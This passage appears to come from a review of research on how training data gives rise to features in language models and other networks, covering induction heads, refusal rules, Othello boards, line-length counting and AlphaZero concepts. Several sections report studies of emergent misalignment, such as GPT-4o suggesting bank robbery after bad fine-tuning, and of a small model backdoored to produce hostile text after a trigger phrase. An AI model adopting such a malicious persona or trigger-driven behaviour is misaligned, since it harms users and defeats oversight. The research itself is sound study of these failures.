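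The heads still formed with either kind of edit, and the models eventually reached similar scores. In Pythia-14M, the induction score rose even when the researchers blocked learning from a random 95% of the examples during part of this period. Chen and colleagues call the top examples necessary for the heads to develop, but the results support only the claim that these examples affect when the heads develop. Their description of the heads' formation as a collective property of the training data fits the evidence better.

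Chen and colleagues found that the influential examples were spread evenly through the period they analysed, even though the head's score rises sharply over a short time. This suggests that the rise did not happen because the model had just met some special text. Influential examples from earlier or later steps also worked better than random ones when they were used during the rise. Evidence seems to accumulate until the head forms, with some text supplying more of it per example.

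To test the simpler explanation that any text with repeated pairs of tokens has this effect, Chen and colleagues inserted text with the same repeated pairs and triples as the top examples, matched for subject area and variety of tokens. The top examples still had a stronger effect.

Examples chosen for one induction head also affected the others. In Pythia-160M, some heads became weaker while others became stronger, and one head's score fell by 0.26. A researcher who followed only that head might wrongly conclude that the model had lost an ability that had moved elsewhere.

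### Causes that share no topic with the feature

The most influential examples were XML files full of encoded data, LaTeX documents, program code, database rows and nonsense strings such as "Aczg" repeated many times. An induction head works on a much wider range of text than these examples, and can help a model repeat a surname in a novel as well as a tag in an XML file.

A topic inventory would put these examples under headings such as software or mathematics, not copying, and a search for articles about copying would miss them. The examples that produced the head share a structure with its function, repetition over long distances, which none of the topic lists records. Studies that relate a concept's frequency to how a model represents it have the same problem, because they count only the text that mentions the concept.

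Chen and colleagues tested the role of structure more directly. They had a language model describe the patterns in 2,000 top examples from Pythia-14M and write programs that generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this text during training raised the induction scores of all four models by 10–16%, for example from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest. Pythia-160M gained more from Pythia-14M's patterns (9.8%) than from its own (2.6%). The generated text had new content but a similar structure, so structure is the more likely cause of the gains.

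For larger models, researchers have ranked training examples but have not retrained the models. In OLMo-2-7B, the top examples for an induction head included monthly figures in a fixed format and lists of similar search phrases, which suggests a looser kind of repetition. Ranking them took 384 hours of processor time on A100 graphics chips, compared with about 12 for Pythia-14M.

There is much less evidence for autoencoder latents. Chen and colleagues show a few top-ranked examples for two latents in Pythia-70M. The top examples for a latent related to LaTeX math notation contain such notation, and those for a latent related to line breaks contain many line breaks. One would also expect these texts to activate the latents, so they don't show that the method finds what caused the latents to form. Chen and colleagues did not retrain the model for either latent.

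The paper's general recipe would compute a latent's influence within its encoder and decoder weights, but those weights belong to the autoencoder. Training examples that influence them might explain how the autoencoder learned the latent but not how the language model learned the feature.

### Tracing a direction

An attention head has its own parameters, while a direction in activation space depends on all the layers before it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, avoid this problem by leaving the parameters broad and changing only the property $f$. They take a direction $v$, from a probe or a latent for instance, and measure how strongly the activation $a(x)$ on a test text $x$ points along it. With the same sign convention as before, the influence of a training example is

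$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta \big(v \cdot a(x)\big)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$$

Ordinary influence functions usually measure how a training example affects the model's loss on one particular answer, so they tend to favour training text with similar wording. Kowal and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple word matching found the training text behind a fact about as well as influence functions, or better. A direction for a trait such as malice should depend less on the words of any one answer.

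They also derive cheaper versions of the formula in four steps:

1. Ignore curvature by replacing $H$ with the identity matrix.
2. Assume that a change to the parameters affects the activations on the training text and the test text in the same simple way. The score becomes $-v \cdot \nabla_a L(z)$, where $\nabla_a L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. The test text no longer matters.
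3. Approximate this gradient by comparing the activation on the answer in the training data, $y$, with the activation on the answer that the model would give itself, $y'$. This gives a method called Projection Difference, with the score $v \cdot [a(x, y) - a(x, y')]$.
4. Leave out the model's own answer, which gives the Vector Filter, $v \cdot a(x, y)$.

In the last two steps, $x$ is the question in the training example. Step 3 is a plausible shortcut rather than strict algebra.

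The Vector Filter measures how strongly a training example activates the direction. The derivation therefore shows what must be true for the text that activates a direction to be a good guide to the training text that produced it. Curvature must not matter much, the training and test texts must affect the activations in similar ways, and the model must not already give answers that activate the direction. If it already does, training on more such answers changes little.

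### Retraining on filtered data

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. Their four datasets contained biased opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Half of the answers in each dataset were harmless.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B separately on several datasets and ranked the examples in each by their influence on a direction for "evil" behaviour. They then removed the most or least influential examples, trained again and had another language model rate how evil the answers were. Removing the most influential examples lowered the rating in every case. Training on only the top 10–20% could make the model considerably more evil than training on the full dataset. For insecure code,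 the rating was about 1 out of 100 with the full dataset and roughly ten times higher with only the top examples.

Concept Influence worked best overall for this trait. The Vector Filter did well on opinions and medical advice, which resemble the test questions, but sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples among the mathematics problems. An arithmetic mistake does not look malicious, so a method that measures activation has little to detect. The times below are for 1,000 training examples.

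| Method | What it measures | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary influence function | Effect on the loss for test answers | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Effect on the direction | 1,170 |
| Projection Difference | Activation compared with the model's own answer | 142 |
| Vector Filter | Activation alone | 57 |

The first two times exclude the work of computing the inverse curvature matrix, so the real difference is larger.

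Activation was a better guide in a more ordinary dataset of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on the 5% that the Vector Filter ranked safest gave a rating of 0.8, with the same score for following instructions. No other method Kowal and colleagues tried did better.

All of this evidence concerns fine-tuning. The direction for evil behaviour existed before fine-tuning on any of the four datasets, so the experiments show which examples strengthen it but not which pretraining text produced it.

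The retraining experiments also used directions for character traits rather than autoencoder latents, which served mainly to sort the training examples into groups. For one question about revenge, ordinary influence functions pointed to groups such as legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence pointed to slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, among others. Kowal and colleagues did use latents as targets in one small model, which they trained to produce hostile text after a trigger phrase. They picked crosscoder latents that seemed to be new after this training. Influence scores for these latents separated the examples with the trigger from the rest well, with an area under the precision–recall curve of up to 0.946, but they did not remove those examples and retrain the model.

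### Changes in a rule for refusal

A training example can also change how a model uses features that it already has. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied this for refusals in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They chose 75 latents whose activity differed between harmful and harmless requests, and fitted a linear rule that predicts from these latents how likely the model is to answer "I can't". If $X$ holds the latent values for each request and $Y$ the logarithm of the probability of refusal, the weights of the rule are

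$$W = U^{-1} X^\top Y, \qquad U = X^\top X + \lambda I$$

where $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. They then took one training step on a single example and measured the changes in the latents, $\Delta X$, and in refusal, $\Delta Y$. The weights change by approximately

$$\Delta W \approx U^{-1}\big[\Delta X^\top (Y - XW) - X^\top \Delta X\, W\big] + U^{-1} X^\top \Delta Y$$

where $Y - XW$ is the error of the rule before the training step. The first part comes from $\Delta X$ and the second from $\Delta Y$. This separates two effects of an example, since it may change which latents are active or change how readily the model refuses when they are.

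They applied this to 200 examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. Many examples affected latents unrelated to their subject. A refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog increased the weight of a latent for violent scenes, as expected. It also increased the weights of latents for descriptions of religious and ethnic groups, and moved a latent for copyright questions towards compliance.

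The linear rule is only a rough description of the model. On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, it predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, while always guessing the more common outcome would give 68.0%. It beat that baseline by more on harmful requests alone, half of which led to refusals, with 63.9% accuracy against 50% for guessing. A training example could therefore have a large effect on refusal that the rule does not capture.

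Habibi and colleagues also fine-tuned the model after removing flagged examples that human reviewers judged to affect mainly the wrong latents. Accuracy on 200 test requests rose from 79.5% with all the examples to 84.0%, a difference of nine requests. The original model scored 85.0%, so the filtering mostly undid damage from the fine-tuning. The experiment used one random seed and did not include a comparison run with the same number of examples removed at random. The dictionary was fixed before fine-tuning, so the method could not detect any new features.

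### A latent for a toxic persona

The clearest case of a latent that strongly affects behaviour but has an unknown origin is in the OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

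To find what fine-tuning had changed inside the model, researchers used a dictionary of 2.1 million latents trained on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They measured each latent's average value on 44 questions that might bring out bad behaviour, before and after fine-tuning. They then took the 1,000 latents that had increased most and tested each by adding its direction to the model's activations.

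One latent had the strongest effect. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers in the style of a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. The latent also separated all the misaligned models in the comparison from the aligned ones. It became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect, although harmful answers appeared in the tests only once the incorrect share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

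The latent already affected the original model, so it must have formed before the fine-tuning on bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned a range of characters during pretraining, and that the fine-tuning strengthened an unpleasant one because such a character would give bad advice.

The text that most activates the latent fits this explanation. It consists mainly of quotations from morally questionable characters and, in chat data, requests for the model to play a character without rules, so Wang and colleagues named the latent "toxic persona". These texts are good evidence of what the latent represents, but only weak evidence of where it came from. They came from two public datasets rather than the pretraining data used for the dictionary, and no one removed such quotations and retrained the model.

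### Villains on the web

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended the search for origins using four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They found 25 latents that could cause misaligned answers when strengthened. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one of them made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice.

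For 23 of these latents, they then ranked a million web pages by the latent's average value on each page. The top pages included descriptions of villains from fan sites, accounts of abuse and control, and sarcastic opinion pieces. The top pages for villain and domination latents were concentrated in a few topics. Those for sarcasm and similar styles were spread across many topics, in some cases with none accounting for more than 10% of the pages, so a topic inventory would not have revealed what they had in common.

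Next, they fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 pages that most activated one of its latents. The latent became more active in 21 of 23 cases, so the pages did push the models in the expected direction. To see whether such pages could also cause misaligned behaviour, Vetter and colleagues selected suitable ones for three latents and turned them into answers to invented questions. They made one version that kept the human text and another in which a language model wrote a new question and answer based on the page. These are the highest rates of misalignment for Gemma 3 27B:

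| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice written by a model | 35.0% | 5.4% |
| Human text from activating pages | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Model-written answers based on activating pages | 10.4% | 9.6% |

Training on model-written answers based on random pages led to 4.0% misaligned answers at the same settings. The content of the activating pages therefore had an effect, but only after a model had rewritten it. The experiment doesn't show whether the rewriting mattered because of the question-and-answer format or because of something about the way language models write.

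The pages activate the latents, and further training on the pages can strengthen the latents. But as Vetter and colleagues acknowledge, neither fact shows that similar pages created the latents during pretraining. They could not check whether the four models had read these pages, because the models' original training data is not public, and they did not have the computing budget to remove or add such pages during pretraining.

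### What only retraining can show

Chen and colleagues have the best evidence about where features come from, because they changed the training data while attention heads were forming. They showed that particular examples can make a head form faster. The other studies, except the one on the small model with the trigger phrase, start with directions or latents that a model already has, so their results concern what strengthens a feature or changes its use.

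To trace a feature to its origin, researchers would need to rank the pretraining examples twice, once by their influence while the feature was forming and once by how strongly they activate it in the trained model. They could then train some new models without the top examples from one list, some without the top examples from the other, and some without random examples on the same topics. If removing the influential examples delayed the feature much more than removing the activating ones, activation would be a poor guide to what caused the feature. For example, villain stories might strongly activate a toxic persona feature even though arguments in online forums contributed more to forming it.

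A new dictionary for the retrained model might lack the latent only because it was trained with a different random seed, since separately trained dictionaries can share as few as 30% of their latents. A crosscoder trained on both models, or a probe fitted to the same labelled texts, would give a fairer comparison. The experiment would also need several training runs with different seeds, because the order of the data can change which examples seem influential.

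Redundancy in the training data is a deeper problem. Suppose a model forms a feature if its training data include either of two collections of documents, A or B. Removing either one alone has no effect, but removing both prevents the feature from forming. A method based on small changes to the full dataset could therefore give both collections a score near zero.

Barez and colleagues describe a method called datamodels that can detect cases where either of two collections of training examples, A or B, is enough to produce a feature. Researchers train many models on random parts of the data, then fit a linear regression that predicts a result, here whether the feature forms, from which examples were present. If each collection is included half the time, independently of the other, the feature forms in every model trained with A and in half of those trained without it. The regression therefore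 gives A a weight of 0.5, and B the same. The method requires many training runs, which is manageable for small models but not for the largest ones.

Induction heads depend on repetition, which occurs in many kinds of text. This suggests that general features often have redundant sources in the training data. Preventing one from forming may require removing a whole kind of text. A latent for one London borough may depend on far fewer documents, so it would be a more practical first target to trace.

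## Features that serve computation and appear in no topic list

Some features represent intermediate quantities that a model needs to make a prediction but that, unlike a London borough, no document is about. In an archive of old emails where no line is longer than 72 characters, for example, a model can predict the next line break only if it tracks the length of the current line, which none of the emails discuss. Memorising where to break every possible line would take more parameters than any model has, whereas a single number, the length so far, summarises all lines of that length.

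Training improves a model's predictions without prescribing how the model computes them, so any quantity that helps can become a feature. One result is induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Researchers have examined several others closely enough to test what they do.

### Waves in modular addition

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock face, where 8 + 7 = 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers that wrap around at 113. The numbers entered the network as unrelated symbols, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, each with its sum, and tested it on the rest.

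The trained network places each number on several circles. For a frequency $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/113$. The number $a$ then has the coordinates $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, which trace waves as $a$ increases. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and the network does this with two trigonometric identities:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

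On a clock with twelve numbers, each step is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°.

| Number | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| 7 | −0.87 | −0.5 |

The identities give

$$\cos = (-0.5)(-0.87) - (-0.87)(-0.5) = 0$$

$$\sin = (-0.87)(-0.87) + (-0.5)(-0.5) \approx 0.75 + 0.25 = 1$$

A cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 mean an angle of 90°, which is the position of 3. To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate $c$ by

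$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

In the example, 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9 scores −1.

With 113 numbers, one wave separates the answers poorly. At $k = 14$, for example, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five waves count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the same wrong answer totals 1.4.

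Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the calculation. Five cosines and five sines make ten directions in the activations of the network's neurons. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss. Removing them and keeping everything else raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 for giving every answer the same probability.

The waves come from the training data and a restriction on the network together, since a lookup table fits the training pairs just as well. The network quickly memorised those pairs but failed on the others, and it reached nearly perfect accuracy on new pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the data. It never reached that accuracy without a penalty on large weights or some similar restriction.

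*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found waves, combined by the same identities, in an image generator trained on pictures of the numbers. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained on modular multiplication need only a few waves, in the exponents of the numbers. Researchers had looked for waves in the numbers themselves, where the networks seemed to use nearly every frequency. When multiplication wraps around at 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. Since 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, their product is $3^5$, which is 5.

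The language model Llama-3.1-8B uses waves to answer questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Their periods include 2, 5 and 10, as they do when the model adds numbers, so they differ from the twelve-month circle that word co-occurrence produces. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model to bring these waves closer to perfect circles, without training it on any answers. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, about as much as with ordinary fine-tuning. But copying only the improved circles into the original model raised accuracy to just 37.3%, so the fine-tuning must also have changed something else that matters.

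### The board in a model of Othello moves

The original Othello experiment tested whether a model trained on lists of moves merely memorises which moves tend to follow others. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer model on 20 million games of randomly chosen legal moves. Each of its 60 tokens stood for one square. The model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation of games, they trained another model on data that left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on games it had never seen was 0.02%.

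The best nonlinear probe misread 1.7% of the squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The linear probes described earlier, which read the board by player instead of by colour, come from *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023). One advantage of coding the board by player is that the model needs one rule for legal moves instead of one for each colour, because a legal move has to trap the opponent's discs between two of the player's own.

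Both groups then edited the model's internal representation of the board and checked whether the model's predictions matched the legal moves on the new board. An error is a legal move the model left out or an illegal one it included.

| Edit | Errors per position without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards that no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
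| Change a disc's owner by adding one vector per layer (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Empty a square in the same way | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The results on unreachable boards are the hardest to explain by memorised sequences, because no game in the training data could have led to those boards. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the study with seven families of models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and also found support for an internal board.

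Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the model often had the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than it had the complete board. They suggest that a simpler rule may be enough when few squares are empty. But editing the board late in the game still worked, with 0.11 errors per position, so the model seems to use both the board and a simpler rule.

They also found a feature for discs that the latest move has flipped. A person who updates a board turn by turn would need this information, but a transformer has too few layers to replay a whole game that way. It is unclear why the model represents this information, but the feature does affect its predictions. Subtracting the feature's direction for one flipped disc cut the errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

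### Characters in a line

Text with a fixed line width is common in source code, chat logs and court rulings. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in such text. They removed the breaks from a collection of prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model predicted the breaks well at every width.

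In one of the paper's examples, lines are limited to 50 characters and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 with the space before it, so the line has to break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to 46 and fits. The model isn't given the token lengths or the limit, so it has to learn the length of each token, add up the lengths, work out the limit from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word before producing it.

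In a dictionary of 10 million latents, Gurnee and colleagues found ten that track the number of characters so far in a line. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the line grows. When the researchers averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisted curve, with each latent covering part of it. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. The curve is a compromise between giving each count a separate direction, which would take 150 dimensions, and placing the counts along a straight line, which would have to be very long to keep neighbouring counts apart.

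The curve also lets the model compare the current count with the line width. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the count so that it lines up, slightly shifted, with the curve for the line width. These heads attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A single head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different shifts. Near the end of the network, the remaining space and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't, with an AUROC of 0.91 on real text.

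Removing the six dimensions made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum". These tests show that the model uses the count. A linear probe had predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but it could not show that the model uses it, and it would have suggested that the model represents the count along a straight line instead of a curve.

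Some of the mechanism's errors seem to reflect the model's training data. The symbol "@@" marks sections in git diffs, a format for listing changes to code. When the researchers inserted it into the aluminum example without changing the line's length, heads that normally look back to the previous line break also attended to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the break correctly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and most of the disruptive ones were related to code or separators. A plausible explanation is that the model learned from diffs to start counting at "@@", although only retraining without diffs could confirm this.

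Todd and colleagues found a similar curve in Llama-3.1-8B, where three dimensions held 96.8% of the variation between the averages. Removing them made the line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had little effect. As with the months, training the model towards an ideal curve helped, cutting the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, but copying the improved curve into the original model made little difference.

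### Names that a model recognises

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found latents that seem to describe the model itself, rather than a property of the text such as line length. They asked Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name "known" if the model gave at least two correct facts and "unknown" if every answer was wrong, and left out the cases in between.

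For each latent, they compared how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names. They then ranked the latents by their smallest difference across the four categories and chose the highest, which favours latents that work for all four. The best latents were in the middle layers. One latent is active on "Michael Jordan" and another on "Michael Joordan". The same pair distinguishes the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" from an invented "Turquoise Submarine". On 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" latents were more active and the "known" latents less active, as expected.

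To test what the latents do, Ferrando and colleagues added each latent's direction to the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model decline to answer almost every question, even about a famous player. Adding the "known" direction led it to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, but reduced refusals only slightly on average. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

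The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions, so recognizing names must have served some other purpose first. It may partly have helped the model retrieve facts. Certain attention heads copy facts from a name to the end of the question, and they attend less to unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention to known names as well.

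The study also found a latent related to wrong answers in an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B. Its value just before an answer separated correct answers from mistakes with an AUROC of 0.73, which is too weak to predict individual mistakes reliably. In ordinary text, the latent responds to statements that something is undisclosed or under investigation. A feature for missing information in news reports may therefore also track information the model lacks.

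### Dense latents, output features and misspelled text

Most latents are active on few tokens, but some, called dense latents, are active on more than 10%. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* tested whether these are by-products of the autoencoder. The researchers removed the directions of the dense latents from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new autoencoder on the rest, which learned almost no dense latents. When they removed the same number of ordinary directions instead, dense latents appeared as before, so they come from the activations.

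Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions, because a latent cannot be negative and an autoencoder needs two of them to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Some dense latents track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. One pair in a late layer tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token. Other dense latents change their meaning with the text. In one passage a pair separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer, and in another the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. An inventory with fixed definitions cannot include a feature like that. The study explains fewer than half of the dense latents, and some of the rest may be mixtures of several sparse features.

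Other latents prepare an output instead of describing the input. In Gemma 2 2B's last layer, a fifth of the dense latents raise or lower the probability of tokens that begin with a particular letter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents that make a line break more likely when the next word would overrun the line. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) describes latents in Pythia-70M that lead to a plural verb. Removing the plural features from a phrase such as "the men in the park" made the model continue with a singular verb. Removing the corresponding singular features had less effect, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default. A search for passages about plural verbs would find grammar lessons rather than the sentences in which these latents act.

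Latents can also become active on text that contains none of what they usually respond to. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small model on correctly spelled children's stories, then trained autoencoders on the model's activations for the same stories. When they put a typo in every word of new stories, nearly 30% more latents were active in one of the middle layers. Typos in exam questions produced a similar rise in Llama 3.1 8B, and typos in 5% of the words reduced its accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%.

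Suresh and colleagues conclude that the models infer spurious concepts from unfamiliar text. But the autoencoder may need more latents to approximate an activation unlike any in its training data, even if the model infers nothing extra. Training a second autoencoder on misspelled stories would help distinguish these explanations, because the rise in active latents should shrink if the autoencoder caused it. Under either explanation, the latents already existed, so their activity on misspelled text is not evidence of a new abstraction.

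### How far each feature is absent from the data

An abstraction can be absent from the data because it is unnamed, unlisted or unrecoverable, and the four main cases differ in this respect.

| Feature | Unnamed | Unlisted | Unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves in modular addition | Yes | Yes | Only the choice of frequencies |
| Owner of a disc in Othello | Yes | Yes, in a list of moves | No |
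| Characters in the current line | No | Yes, in a list of topics | No |
| Whether the model recognises a name | Partly | Yes, in a list of topics | Possibly |

Any large collection of web text mentions character counts, in phrases such as "80 characters per line", but the text doesn't label each line with its count. A short program can compute the count from the raw text. Nearly every concept that people have discussed has a name somewhere on the web, so "unnamed" is a useful category for small models trained on numbers or moves but much less useful for large language models.

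An analyst with the complete addition table could predict that waves would solve the task, but not which five frequencies a network would use. If $a + b = c$, doubling all three numbers gives another correct sum. Doubling every number in the table therefore keeps it valid but turns waves of one frequency into waves of another, so the table gives no reason to use frequency 14 rather than 15. The choice must come from the network's random starting weights or from which pairs were in the training sample.

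Recognition is harder to classify. People write that they have never heard of someone, so the general idea has a name in the data. But the people who wrote Gemma's training text could not have described what Gemma would recall, because that depends on the model's size and training as well as on which names are common in the text. The dense latents that track the model's uncertainty about the next token are hard to classify for the same reason.

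### Construction or recovery

Li and colleagues distinguish between a network learning a long list of correlations and learning the process that generated its data. The results of editing the network's internal board support the second possibility, at least for Othello, but people can still disagree about what the network contributed.

On one reading, each network recovered a variable that helped produce its training data, from the traces that variable left there. The program that generated the Othello games had to keep track of the board to choose legal moves. The person or software that wrapped the emails used a limit on line length. The sum modulo 113 determined every answer in the addition data.

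On the other reading, the network built something that nobody supplied, such as a board or a count. An ordinary computer program adds modulo 113 by subtracting 113 when the sum is 113 or more, while the network uses sines and cosines. An Othello program can store discs as black or white, while the model stores them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The memorising network fits the training data well without the abstraction.

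Separating the variable from its encoding resolves much of this disagreement. Suppose one program stores an Othello board by colour, another stores it by player, and both produce the same list of games. Which program wrote the list cannot affect a model trained on it. The model's encoding must therefore come from the rules, the network and the training method, even if the variable comes from the process that generated the data.

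Comparing many networks that solve the same task could show how far the task determines their encoding. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence on both sides. One earlier proof showed that waves maximise the margin, the gap between the scores of the right answer and the best wrong one, which helps explain why training would favour them. But other work found that changing the training settings could produce a different mechanism, and that transformers use far fewer frequencies than simpler networks.

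A better test for the variable is to change the process that wraps the text. In a proportional font, an "m" is wider than an "i", so a word processor breaks lines by printed width rather than character count. Researchers could train one model on text wrapped that way and another on text wrapped by character count. If the first model's feature followed printed width, that would be good evidence that the model had recovered the variable. If it still counted characters, the count would be the network's own approximation, since nothing in the process used it. Gurnee and colleagues mention that a model could in principle infer a font and measure widths in pixels.

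Recognition fits the recovery reading least well, because no process that wrote the training text used Gemma's memory as a variable. A simpler possibility is that the latents track how often a name appears in the corpus, which an analyst could count. Comparing known with unknown names does not show whether the latents track memory or frequency, because common names are usually the known ones.

Comparing two models of different sizes trained on the same corpus could separate the explanations. The larger model would recall facts about some names that the smaller one could not. If the "known" latent were active on those names only in the larger model, no count taken from the corpus could explain the difference. If it were equally active in both, frequency would be the better explanation.

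## Tests for concepts that people had not named

Character counts, waves and the ownership of discs were familiar ideas before anyone found them inside a model. It is harder to show that a latent represents a concept people have never named, because a latent can lack a good description for other reasons. The describing model may have failed to identify a familiar concept, or the latent may be a fragment of one, a mixture of several, or a by-product of the autoencoder.

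An unexpected discovery may also involve a familiar concept. Peng and colleagues recommend autoencoders for discovering "unknown" concepts, by which they mean concepts that a researcher could not have specified beforehand as the answer to a question. For example, a researcher may understand surprise without knowing that it predicts clicks on headlines.

One way to show that a concept is new to people is to teach it to experts. If they cannot apply it at first but can apply it to new cases after studying some examples, the examples probably share something that the experts were not already using.

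### Concept vectors from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero, a chess program that plays better than any person, for concepts that people had not named. The program learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations.

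To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late, the researchers took two versions of it that differed by 75 Elo points, the usual measure of playing strength, and kept positions where the two preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that the search preferred with a worse one. If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the network's activations after $t$ moves of the better and worse lines, the concept vector $v$ is the solution to

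$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every } t \le T$$

where $T$ is the length of the line. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values in $v$, sets most of them to zero. The inequality has to hold by some positive margin, since otherwise $v = 0$ would satisfy it. When the better line works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Worse lines that branch off at later moves add more inequalities, which leave fewer vectors to choose from.

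As an invented example, suppose the better line's activations exceed the worse line's by $(3, 1)$ after one move and by $(2, -1)$ after two, and the margin is 1. The solution is $v = (0.5, 0)$, which gives the second activation zero weight because its difference changes sign.

Many of the vectors found this way may represent concepts that people already know, or that apply to only a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore filtered them, first keeping only concepts that they could teach to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrate the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. For the rest, the student improved as much from 50 passes through a small set of positions as it would have from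 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. But training on the concept positions also made students better at random positions, so part of what they learned was general chess skill.

### Novelty measured against human games

A concept that a weaker network can learn may still be common knowledge among people. Schut and colleagues therefore ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and compared the activations. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and those from the human games spanned 7,857. In the layer that chooses moves, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The positions from AlphaZero's games were no more varied than those from the human games, so the researchers looked for new concepts in these two layers.

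They then measured how well each concept vector could be rebuilt from the $k$ main directions of each set of games:

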